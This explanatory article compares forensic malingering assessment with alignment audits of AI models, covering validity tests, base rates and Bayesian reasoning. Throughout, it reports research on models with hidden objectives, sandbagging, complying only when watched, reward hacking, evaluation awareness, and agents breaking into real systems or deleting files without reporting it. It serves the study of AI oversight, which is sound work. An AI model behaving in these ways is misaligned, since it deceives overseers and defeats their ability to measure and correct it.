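# Detecting Hidden Motives in AI Systems: Lessons from the Assessment of Malingering

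## What clinicians and AI auditors are each trying to detect

Malingering is the deliberate faking or gross exaggeration of symptoms for an external reward, such as an insurance payment or a lighter sentence. Forensic psychologists, psychiatrists and neuropsychologists have spent decades developing ways to detect it, because the people they examine often have a good reason to look ill. AI auditors now face a related problem. They test a model before its release to find out what it can do and how it will behave, but a model that can tell a test from ordinary use could mislead them about either. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried a method from malingering assessment on language models and called the clinical problem "structurally similar". How similar the two problems are depends on what each profession is looking for in its evaluee, the person or AI model under assessment.

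### Malingering

The usual definition of malingering comes from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. *A case report and literature review of cognitive malingering and psychopathology* (Bosso, Vischia and colleagues, 2022) quotes it as the "intentional production of false or grossly exaggerated physical or psychological symptoms". The motive must be an external incentive, and the manual's examples are escaping military duty, work or prosecution, and obtaining money or drugs.

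The definition requires both intention and an external incentive, and a clinician needs evidence for each. Someone who exaggerates by accident, through careless answers or a mistaken idea of the illness, doesn't meet the first requirement. Someone with factitious disorder (Munchausen syndrome is the best-known form) produces symptoms on purpose but for a psychological benefit, such as relief from anxiety, and doesn't meet the second. When a clinician can show that symptoms are deliberate but not why, the safer term is "feigning", which doesn't imply a reason.

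The DSM-5 does not classify malingering as a mental disorder, but malingering commonly coexists with real mental illness, according to *Malingering of Psychotic Symptoms in Psychiatric Settings* (Bellman, Chinthalapally and colleagues, 2022). Bosso and colleagues report a case in which the two are hard to separate. A man of about 60, under house arrest after his release from prison, scored 10 out of 30 on a standard dementia screening test and failed to count from one to ten. Repeated brain scans showed no damage. His vocabulary seemed largely intact in conversation, yet he did poorly on formal tests of naming and word fluency. Doctors had first diagnosed him with depression in 1993, the year his legal problems began. These details are suspicious, but they do not establish how much of his depression was real.

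Clinicians most often have to consider malingering when money or liberty is at stake. Bosso and colleagues cite older estimates of probable malingering in 29% of personal injury cases, 30% of disability cases and 19% of criminal cases, compared with 8% of medical cases. In legal settings, the clinician gives an opinion and someone else decides. *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder*, an article on a condition whose real symptoms can look faked, leaves the court to decide whether someone is deliberately exaggerating, with the expert's view as one input.

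Clinicians also have reason to detect low effort outside the courtroom. A patient who makes little effort on a memory test gets a low score, and a clinician who takes that score at face value may diagnose an impairment that isn't there. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*, a review of how often patients fail validity checks, warns that this can lead to ineffective or even harmful treatment. Clinicians therefore add these checks to measure whether a patient's answers can be trusted.

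### Hidden objectives and sandbagging

Developers train modern AI models on examples and rewards rather than programming goals into them directly, so they have to infer a model's goals from its behaviour. An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has goals that its developers did not intend. The hardest case is a hidden objective, a goal that shapes the model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose when asked.

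Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a concrete example. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second AI system that scores their answers in place of a human judge. Researchers taught one of Anthropic's Claude models that reward models have 52 biases, all invented, such as giving a high score to any recipe containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases. It also exploited the other five, which is decent evidence that it had a general aim of getting a high score from the reward model and not just a collection of habits. Finally, they trained the model never to admit this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three identified the aim. The fourth had no access to the training data.

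Such a model is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Researchers deliberately train it to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 56 models for practising audits. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and is trained to resist confessing. Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined one published set and found that its written reasoning scored less than half as high for naturalness as the original model's. A detection method's results on a damaged model may not hold for an undamaged one.

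Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a model that hides such an ability could be deployed with too few safeguards. They built "password-locked" models, which do badly on a test unless a certain string appears in the prompt. The password lets researchers confirm that the ability is there but gives the model no reason to hide it, so in clinical terms the underperformance is closer to feigning than to malingering.

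Ordinary training could produce a model that behaves well only when judged, because training penalises only the violations that a person or monitoring system notices. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, compare this to drivers who slow down before a speed camera and speed up after it. They argue that training favours such behaviour, without claiming that any particular model has learned it. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tested the mechanism. They trained a model only in sessions where it could find signs of monitoring, so that always complying and complying only when watched earned the same reward. Across the tasks, the gap between watched and unwatched compliance grew from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95. But they had first given this model a strong goal of helping users and a habit of treating rules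 as means to an end. A control model without those traits showed no such pattern on two of the three tasks, and only some of it on the third. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce this behaviour, but provides little evidence of how often it does.

Developers already run alignment audits before release. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* mentions an audit of Claude Opus 4 that covered tendencies such as sycophancy, or telling users what they would like to hear. Nobody has shown that a released model has a lasting malign goal. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, makes this point but also notes that models have concealed abilities and resisted correction in staged tests. Clinicians know that malingerers exist and argue about how many there are, while auditors looking for hidden goals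 are partly preparing for a kind of model they have so far had to build themselves.

### How a check can be wrong

Any check for deception makes mistakes in both directions. Sensitivity is the share of deceptive evaluees that the check flags. Specificity is the share of honest evaluees that it passes. The base rate is how common deception is among the evaluees before anyone gives them a test. Imagine 100 people claiming compensation for a head injury, 30 of whom are feigning, and a check that gives these results:

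| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feigning | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Honest | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The base rate is 30%. Sensitivity is 18 out of 30, or 60%, and specificity is 63 out of 70, or 90%. A judge or an insurer instead wants to know how likely it is that a flagged claimant is feigning. This is the positive predictive value, which here is 18 out of 25, or 72%.

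Now suppose that only 10 of the 100 are feigning. The same check flags 6 of them and 9 of the 90 honest claimants, so most of the people it flags are honest. The positive predictive value has dropped to 40%, although the check has not changed. Statisticians generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains, while predictive values change with the base rate. There is also a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. A stricter pass mark would catch some of the 12 feigners who got through in the earlier example, but it would also flag more honest people.

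The same arithmetic applies to AI audits. Taylor and colleagues gave investigators five models, two of which were sandbagging. Before the investigators could use methods that involve further training, they caught one of the two and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. That is a sensitivity of one in two and a specificity of zero, though five models are far too few to estimate either rate. The team that built the models had deliberately given the harmless ones odd habits to provoke false alarms.

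### Faking bad and faking good

The claimants in the table all try to look worse than they are, which psychologists call faking bad. In faking good, also called under-reporting, a person hides faults or problems to look better. *Introducing Machine Learning to Detect Personality Faking-Good in a Male Sample* (Mazza, Monaro and colleagues, 2019) collects examples of under-reporting from settings where people benefit from making a good impression. In one study it cites, about half of job applicants admitted exaggerating their good qualities and over 60% admitted playing down their bad ones. Estimates of how many parents fake good in custody disputes range from 20% to 74%, a spread wide enough to suggest that the studies did not all measure the same thing.

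A larger study of custody cases has a similar problem. Mazza, Burla and colleagues (2019), in *MMPI-2-RF Profiles in Child Custody Litigants*, gave a standard personality questionnaire to 400 Italian parents whom courts had sent for assessment, and judged about 44% of the profiles to be possibly under-reported. They describe these profiles as above the cut-offs on two scales at once. But only 18.3% of the parents reached the cut-off on one of those scales, so the 44% presumably counts parents who reached either cut-off. Even so, the parents scored high on the scales for denial of ordinary faults and mostly low on those for exaggerated symptoms, as one would expect from their incentives.

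AI models can also deceive in both directions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, distinguishes deception about a model's goals from deception about its capabilities in *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), and allows that one model might do both. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, is the counterpart of faking bad, much as a claimant fails a memory test on purpose. A model with a hidden objective is faking good, like the job applicant or the parent who denies having problems.

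Sandbagging matches faking bad imperfectly because the motives differ. A claimant who deliberately fails a memory test wants to look impaired because impairment pays. A model that fails a test of dangerous abilities looks safer, and one of Apollo Research's hypothetical examples is a model that underperforms on such tests in order to be released. The motive for sandbagging is therefore closer to faking good, but sandbagging is grouped with faking bad because it leaves the same kind of evidence. In both cases the examiner has a set of wrong answers and has to decide whether the evaluee could have done better. Clinicians designed performance validity tests for this problem, to check whether someone is doing as well as they can.

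Mazza, Monaro and colleagues observe that most research has investigated faking bad and that faking good remains understudied. Most of the clinical literature therefore bears on sandbagging, and auditors have less to draw on when they search for hidden goals, the focus of most alignment audits. Faking good is also harder to catch in principle, because someone hiding a problem only has to answer as a person without it would, whereas an examiner can compare invented symptoms with those of real patients.

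Language models tend to give favourable answers on questionnaires even without a hidden goal. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models on personality questionnaires, instructing them to answer honestly and then to fake good. Scores shifted a great deal on ordinary rating scales, but much less when the models had to choose between equally flattering statements. Because the models were following instructions, the shift measures how easily the questionnaires can be faked and does not show that the models had anything to hide.

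### How the evaluees differ

A clinician usually gets one good attempt at a test, since practice and suspicion both change the next result. An auditor can reset a model and run the same test hundreds of times. To judge whether a person has changed, a clinician relies on population norms or on records of how the person used to function. As Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, a researcher who has kept a copy of a model from before some piece of training can test both versions under identical conditions and attribute any stable difference to that training. A difference between single replies proves little, because a model's word choice is partly random and even identical copies give different answers.

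Copying a model is of limited help in detecting a hidden goal, because the copy has the same goal. For a useful comparison, the auditor needs a version from before the goal appeared, but may not know which version that is or be allowed to see it. For this reason, Apollo Research recommends studying a model's training data and earlier saved versions as well as the finished model.

Auditors can also read or alter a model's internal activity while it answers, which is more direct than anything a clinician can do with a claimant. So far the advantage has been limited. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave an automated investigator various tools, it did best with one that only generated more varied prompts. It identified the planted behaviour in 58% of attempts with that tool, compared with 35.5% using plain conversation. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped with some kinds of model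 but not others.

Auditors have to worry more than clinicians do about what the evaluee has read. Schulz and Scheuber point out that a language model's training text includes psychological tests and descriptions of how people answer them. An earlier study had found that GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read accounts of traumatic events and fell after a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other companies to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three got the direction and size of both changes about right. GPT-4's answers may therefore reflect only what the published literature would lead anyone to expect. Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this explanation. A claimant can also read up on malingering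 tests or get advice from a lawyer, but a model may have absorbed most of the published research on those tests, along with papers on how auditors catch models. It may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Clinicians can also compare scores with norms. A score on a memory test is meaningful because large numbers of people, healthy and ill, have taken the same test. The comparison group still has to fit, and Mazza, Burla and colleagues argue that examiners should judge parents in custody cases against norms from forensic settings. Auditors have hardly any population of models to draw on. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) takes an early step by comparing models against a reference cohort of 134 models, a figure inferred from its count of 8,911 pairs. Two catalogue entries that were indistinguishable in the analysis appear to be the same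 model under different names, a problem that doesn't arise with human volunteers. Such a cohort also goes out of date quickly because developers replace their models within months.

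## Estimating how common deception is before testing

An examiner can't interpret a failed check without a base rate, which must come from something other than that person's own result. Clinicians have published dozens of estimates, but many rest on the same tests the estimates are supposed to help interpret. AI auditors have fairly good data on how often particular models misbehave, but hardly any on how many models have a hidden objective.

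### From a test result to a probability

The positive predictive value follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose that a share *b* of evaluees are deceptive and that a check has sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*. Deceptive evaluees who fail the check make up *b* × *Se* of the whole group, and honest evaluees who fail it make up (1 − *b*) × (1 − *Sp*). The positive predictive value is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

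$$PPV = \frac{b \times Se}{b \times Se + (1-b) \times (1-Sp)}$$

Good stand-alone performance validity tests have an average sensitivity of 0.69 and specificity of 0.90, according to a meta-analysis that Jeroen Roor and colleagues cite in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*. The specificity is this high because developers usually set the pass mark so that at most 10% of honest people fail. If 1,000 people take such a test and 100 of them are deceptive, it flags 69 of the deceptive people and 90 of the 900 honest ones. A person who fails therefore has a 43% chance (69/159) of being deceptive.

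The same calculation works for people who pass. In this example, 31 deceptive people and 810 honest people pass, so 3.7% of those who pass are deceptive. The table gives both results for four base rates.

| Base rate | Probability of deception after a failed check | Probability of deception after a passed check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 43% | 3.7% |
| 16% | 57% | 6.2% |
| 35% | 79% | 16% |

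Roor and colleagues illustrate the two middle rows with two epilepsy patients. One wants permission to return to work and has nothing to gain from a bad score, so they use a base rate of 10%. The other has applied for disability benefits, and they use 16%. If both patients fail, the probability that the failure is genuine is 43% for the first and 57% for the second. They don't consider even 57% enough to settle the matter, and recommend giving several independent tests. (Strictly, these are probabilities that the patient was not performing properly, which can also happen through boredom or fatigue. Calling it deception is a further step.)

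The last column matters more for AI because most audits of released models find no hidden goals. Passing a check is reassuring, but less than people tend to assume.

The arithmetic is simpler with odds. A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a result is from a deceptive evaluee than from an honest one. For a failure on this test it is 0.69/0.10, or 6.9, and for a pass it is 0.31/0.90, or about 0.34. Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A failure changes those odds to 6.9 to 9, which is again a probability of 43%. Using odds separates the test's contribution from what the examiner believed beforehand. A failure makes deception more likely than not only if the base rate is above about 13%.

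### Where clinical base rates come from

The easiest way to estimate a base rate is to ask clinicians. *Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain* (Puente-López, Pina and colleagues, 2022) collects several such estimates. Australian psychologists doing medicolegal work put the figure at 5–10%, and British experts at 9.9%. In the Spanish survey, 24 of 40 forensic psychologists thought that between 20% and 40% of their cases carried a risk of feigning, and another 11 thought it was more than 40%. Yet 25 of the same 40 said that their methods could not detect feigning with adequate certainty, which is a reason to doubt their estimates. Clinicians' estimates also change with professional opinion. An early survey of American neuropsychologists found that they expected invalid results from 8% of ordinary clinical referrals, and a later survey put the median at 15%. Roor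 and colleagues attribute the rise partly to greater awareness of the problem.

A second method is to count how many people fail a validity test. Roor and colleagues pooled 47 studies covering 6,484 adults in routine clinical care, excluding forensic cases, and found that 16% failed (95% confidence interval 14–19%). In the four studies that excluded patients with something to gain, 10% failed (5–15%). A lower rate is expected in that group, but the four studies had only 211 patients in total, and the two intervals overlap. The comparison group is also mixed, because about a quarter of all the studies didn't mention incentives.

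Failure rates also depended heavily on the test and the patients. The widely used Word Memory Test had a failure rate of 25%, compared with 9% for the Test of Memory Malingering. By diagnosis, the rate ranged from 6% in Parkinson's disease to 33% in people with psychogenic seizures, which resemble epileptic seizures but have a psychological cause. In one study, 72% of severely ill patients with schizophrenia failed. Their scores correlated with the severity of their symptoms, so Roor and colleagues judged that the standard pass mark was probably misclassifying ill people, and excluded the group from their detailed comparisons.

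There is a problem with using these figures as base rates, as the example of the two epilepsy patients does. A failure rate includes false alarms. If a test has a specificity of 0.90, then 10% of people will fail it even when nobody is underperforming, which is exactly the rate in the four studies without incentives. The expected failure rate *F* is *b* × *Se* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *Sp*), and solving for the base rate gives:

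$$b = \frac{F - (1-Sp)}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

With a failure rate of 16%, this comes to 0.06/0.59, or about 10%. After failing, the patient with the disability claim would then have a 43% probability of invalid performance rather than 57%. With a failure rate of 10%, the estimated base rate is zero, and the other patient's failure would be a false alarm. That zero shouldn't be taken literally, because the correction uses an average specificity and tests differ. In a few of the pooled studies, nobody failed the Test of Memory Malingering, so its false alarm rate in those groups was presumably well below 10%. Still, the correction suggests that 16% is too high a starting point for ordinary patients.

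The third method is to classify each person using several kinds of evidence. Darzi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, reviewed 44 studies that did this. An insurer or employer commissions an independent medical evaluation from a clinician who isn't treating the patient, so everyone in the studies had an incentive to look ill. Among 9,794 examinees, the pooled rate of exaggeration was 35% (31–39%), but individual studies ranged from 17% to 67%. Darzi and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

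Some of that spread must come from real differences between groups of claimants, but the rules for counting a case also varied. The 67% figure came from a study of 42 people with memory complaints, which classed someone as exaggerating if they met any one of six criteria, including having a paid job. Another study in the review required an incentive, poor results on at least two of six effort tests, and at least one outside sign of exaggeration. Rules this different would probably give different rates even for the same people.

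The 44 studies are also not fully independent, because one researcher, K. W. Greve, was first author of 15 of them. And the review's data do not fully support its headline conclusion about sex, that exaggeration may occur in almost half of women and a third of men. Studies in which at least 40% of examinees were women had an average rate of 47%, compared with 31% in the others. But Darzi and colleagues note that the studies did not report rates for each sex separately. They compared whole studies, which may differ in many ways besides the proportion of women, and they chose the 40% dividing line after looking at the data.

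### Circularity

The estimates from independent examinations are partly circular. Most of the studies used criteria that Slick, Sherman and Iverson published in 1999, which require an external incentive and evidence of exaggeration, from test performance or self-report, that illness does not fully explain. In practice, much of that evidence consists of failed validity tests. Most of the chronic pain studies used related criteria, which an examinee could meet by failing two different kinds of validity check.

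If these checks flag too many honest people, the studies will overestimate the base rate. A clinician who later uses that base rate in Bayes' rule will get a positive predictive value that is too high, so the false alarms will make the checks seem more trustworthy. Studying more claimants with the same criteria would not fix this, because every new study would have the same error. It would help to have a way of identifying deceptive people that doesn't depend on the checks. Darzi and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had tested the reliability or validity of the criteria as a whole, and they propose trying the criteria on volunteers, some of whom are told to exaggerate.

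Clinical base rates are still useful. Exaggeration is more common among people pursuing a claim than among patients who want to get back to work, and a clinician who assumed a rate of 1% for disability claimants would be badly wrong. The literature supports a rough range for a given setting, perhaps 20–50% for compensation cases, and a careful clinician would check whether a conclusion holds at both ends of that range.

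### Counting models and counting episodes

For AI models, a base rate could be the share of models that have a hidden objective, or the share of episodes (single task runs or conversations) in which a given model misbehaves. Alignment auditors need the first, because they have to decide whether a particular model has a hidden objective. Almost all the available figures are for the second.

No natural case has been confirmed in a released model, so the rate can't be estimated by counting cases. Model organisms don't help, because researchers choose what share of them have a planted flaw. The absence of confirmed cases is only limited evidence that hidden objectives are rare. Even if auditors had thoroughly examined 78 models (the number with safety reports on one public tracker) and found no hidden objectives, a true rate of up to 3.8% would be consistent with that result at the 95% confidence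 level. That limit assumes that the audits could not miss a case and that each model was an independent draw. If the audits caught only 69% of cases, the limit would rise to 5.5%. Real models are also far from independent. A developer's successive models share data, methods and staff, so a flaw in a training method could affect all of them.

Developers therefore have to argue for a prior, the probability before testing, from other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models it covers, and supports this with four narrower claims. The first is that experience with Anthropic's earlier models suggests such misalignment is unlikely, and the second is that experiments with deliberately adversarial training suggest it is somewhat unlikely. The third is that the training used for these models is somewhat unlikely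 to have produced pervasive misalignment. The fourth relies on an alignment assessment of the models themselves.

In Bayesian terms, the first three claims set the prior and the fourth is the test. This is a sensible way to organise the argument, but it can be circular in the same way as the clinical estimates. Earlier models are evidence of a low base rate only to the extent that someone would have noticed a hidden objective in one of them. If the earlier audits and the new one would miss the same hidden objectives, the clean record and the clean result are close to a single piece of evidence. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would weaken both the record and the result.

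The verbal grades are also a difficulty, because one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%. Outside scrutiny of the argument has been limited so far. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the report.

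Episodes are much easier to count. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task without doing it properly. The score is the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates from the other end of the ranking, including 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

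These figures are useful, but 0.8% is a cheating rate, not the probability that GPT-6.2 Astra has a hidden objective. Ten models that each cheat in 10% of runs have the same average rate as ten models of which one always cheats and the rest never do, so the average doesn't show how many models cheat. A high rate also doesn't imply that anything is hidden, since a model may cheat because training rewarded shortcuts, and admit it when asked. And a model with a hidden objective might never cheat on a test like this, because it would behave well to avoid attention.

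### Why episode rates move

Even as a measure of cheating, an episode rate describes a model only in a particular setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An auditor could honestly report a very low or a very high rate for the same model, depending on whether the agents around it cheated.

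Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and found that increasingly stern warnings against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, although for four models a warning made it more common. The estimate also depends on the denominator. Without any warning, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, but the models succeeded only 41.5% of the time, so successful cheats made up about 15% of all attempts.

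Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier figure of 0.3% from the US standards agency, NIST, for logs from a related benchmark. The two audits used different models, different denominators and different ways of looking for cheating. NIST warns that its figures show what its review tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to check each run for signs of cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

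The estimated rate of a rare, serious incident can change by a factor of thousands depending on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them, or one in 47,000. A much wider scan of 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and nothing else as serious, or one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model could not have broken into anything in them.

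The rate could be high when a model had the opportunity. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and its usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test. If they are recognising tests, the lower rate could be a bad sign, because they may behave worse when they don't think they are being tested. Replaying conversations from ordinary use is one way to get a rate that depends less on artificial tests.

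Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions went unreported, so the collection provides examples but can't be used to estimate how common misbehavior is.

Episode rates are arguably still evidence about hidden objectives. Cawley (2026) states this view in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and it has some experimental support. Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This is a reason to raise one's prior somewhat for a model that cheats half the time. But turning a cheating rate into a probability of a hidden objective would require knowing how often models with and without hidden objectives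 cheat, and we don't have that figure for models with them.

An episode rate does work as a base rate for judging single episodes. Suppose that a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.90 flags one run as cheating. If the run came from GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8% of runs, the probability that the flag is correct is 5%. If it came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8%, the probability is 92%. These figures assume that the run resembles Gray Swan's scenarios, and they depend on its rates, which are uncertain. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, and across that interval the probability that a flag is correct ranges from 8% to 37%.

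### Reporting a result without a settled base rate

An auditor who doesn't know the base rate for hidden objectives can still report how much evidence the audit adds, by publishing a likelihood ratio and the probabilities it implies for a range of priors. Readers who disagree about how common hidden objectives are can then find the result for their own prior and see whether the disagreement matters.

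One automated investigator in *AuditBench* identified planted behaviours in 58% of attempts. To calculate a likelihood ratio, we also need to know how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one. For illustration, we assume that this happens 5% of the time and count every failure to identify the behaviour as a clean result. A positive finding then has a likelihood ratio of 0.58/0.05, or 11.6, and a clean result has one of 0.42/0.95, or 0.44.

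| Prior probability of a hidden objective | After a positive finding | After a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 56% | 4.7% |

The range of priors is a judgement, and an auditor should give reasons for both ends. The lowest prior in the table might suit someone who accepts a developer's argument that its training is very unlikely to produce hidden objectives. The highest might suit someone who gives weight to experiments in which training taught a model to comply only when watched. A positive finding calls for further investigation in all three rows, since even a 1% chance of a serious hidden objective is high for a widely used system. The prior matters much more when deciding whether a clean audit is enough to justify release.

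The false alarm rate in this example is an assumption. If it were 20%, the likelihood ratio of a positive finding would fall from 11.6 to 2.9, and a reader who started at 10% would end at 24% instead of 56%. An auditor should therefore give a range for the likelihood ratio as well, especially when it comes from a handful of models. The first results of the five-model sandbagging exercise would give a ratio of 0.5, which would make an accusation count as evidence of innocence. Auditors with several checks can multiply the ratios as long as the checks err independently.

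A lower false alarm rate would make a clean audit only slightly more informative. Even if the investigator never flagged a model without a hidden objective, it would still miss 42% of the models that have one, so a clean audit would multiply the odds of a hidden objective by 0.42. A developer that wanted the probability to be below 0.1% after such an audit would have to start from a prior of about 0.24% or less, so most of the assurance would come from the prior. Higher sensitivity would help more. With a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a clean audit would divide the odds by 19, and the developer could start from a prior of almost 2%.

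## Checking ability tests for deliberate underperformance

The best-known kind of performance validity test relies on a simple fact about guessing. AI researchers have tried it directly on language models.

### Scores below chance

In a forced-choice test, the person being tested must pick one of a fixed set of answers, usually two, and can't reply "I don't know". *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes a common example, the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM). The examiner shows 50 line drawings, then shows each one again beside a new drawing and asks which of the two the person saw before. Someone who remembers nothing has to guess and will get about 25 right, while someone who remembers a few drawings will do better. An honest person could score well below 25 only through bad luck, so a very low score suggests that the person recognised many of the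 drawings and deliberately chose the new ones instead.

The binomial distribution shows how much bad luck this would take. If every answer is a coin toss, the probability of getting 18 or fewer right out of 50 is

$$P(X \le 18) = \sum_{k=0}^{18} \binom{50}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{50} \approx 0.032$$

or about 3%. It falls to 1.6% for 17 or fewer and to 0.3% for 15 or fewer. *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia*, an article on memory loss that brain damage doesn't explain, describes a woman who scored 26, 15 and 23 on the three parts of the TOMM. A person who guessed throughout would have about a 1% chance of scoring 15 or lower on at least one of the three. Her other two scores look like guessing, which is suspicious in itself, because people who aren't malingering usually do very well on the second part whatever their age.

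The 3% figure overstates the risk of a false alarm, since it applies to an honest person who remembers nothing. Most patients with poor memories still recognise many of the drawings, so they would need much worse luck to score 18. This is why *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls below-chance scores the best determinant of malingering, though strictly they are evidence only of feigning.

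But few malingerers score this badly. A person who knows all 50 answers has to get 33 wrong on purpose to score 17. Someone who only wants to look forgetful might get 20 wrong and score 30, which is comfortably above chance. The rate of below-chance scores also depends on the test. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests in 1,032 people with forensic claims such as head injury or chronic pain, and found below-chance scores less often on the TOMM than on the other two.

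### Easy tests with high pass marks

The TOMM therefore has a pass mark of about 45 out of 50, far above chance. It is much easier than it looks, and the examiner tells the person after each answer whether it was right. Malingerers tend to assume that someone with a bad memory would fail such a test, so they fail it on purpose, while most people with real memory problems pass.

With the higher pass mark, the person who scores 30 fails, but failing is weaker evidence of deliberate underperformance. A below-chance score is suspicious whatever the illness, because even random guessing should do better. A score of 40 is suspicious only because genuine patients rarely score that low. Researchers have to establish this separately for each kind of patient, since patients with severe schizophrenia have a high failure rate.

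Estimates of the TOMM's accuracy vary. In one evaluation, a pass mark of 45 had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 93%, which gives a failed test a likelihood ratio of 8. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, the TOMM caught 16 of 20 volunteers told to malinger, and no honest participant failed, but groups that small leave a lot of uncertainty. Eight of the volunteers correctly named the TOMM as a malingering test, so its purpose isn't well hidden.

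The choice of cut-off depends on which mistake is worse. In *Performance validity in outpatients with multiple sclerosis and cognitive complaints*, failing everyone who scored 84 or less on a 90-point word recognition test gave a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 90%. Lowering the cut-off to 82 raised specificity to 95% but reduced sensitivity to 67%. This made a failure stronger evidence of invalid performance (a likelihood ratio of 13.4 instead of 8.4) but a pass weaker evidence of valid performance. The researchers chose 82 because they particularly wanted to avoid wrongly doubting patients.

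### Checks built into ordinary tests

Stand-alone validity tests take time, and most test only memory. An embedded check is a validity check scored from a test that the clinician is giving anyway, for example by looking for an unusually high number of errors on an attention test. Embedded checks add no time, are harder for the evaluee to notice, and can cover the whole assessment. But a real impairment also causes errors on an attention test. To avoid failing people who are ill, the clinician has to set the cut-off at a very poor score, which lets many fakers pass.

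*The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* reports results for two cut-offs on a word-list memory test. The more lenient one passed 90% of patients but caught only 22% of one group of simulators (healthy people pretending to be impaired) and 6.5% of another. The stricter one caught 47.5% and 29%, but only 57% of patients passed it.

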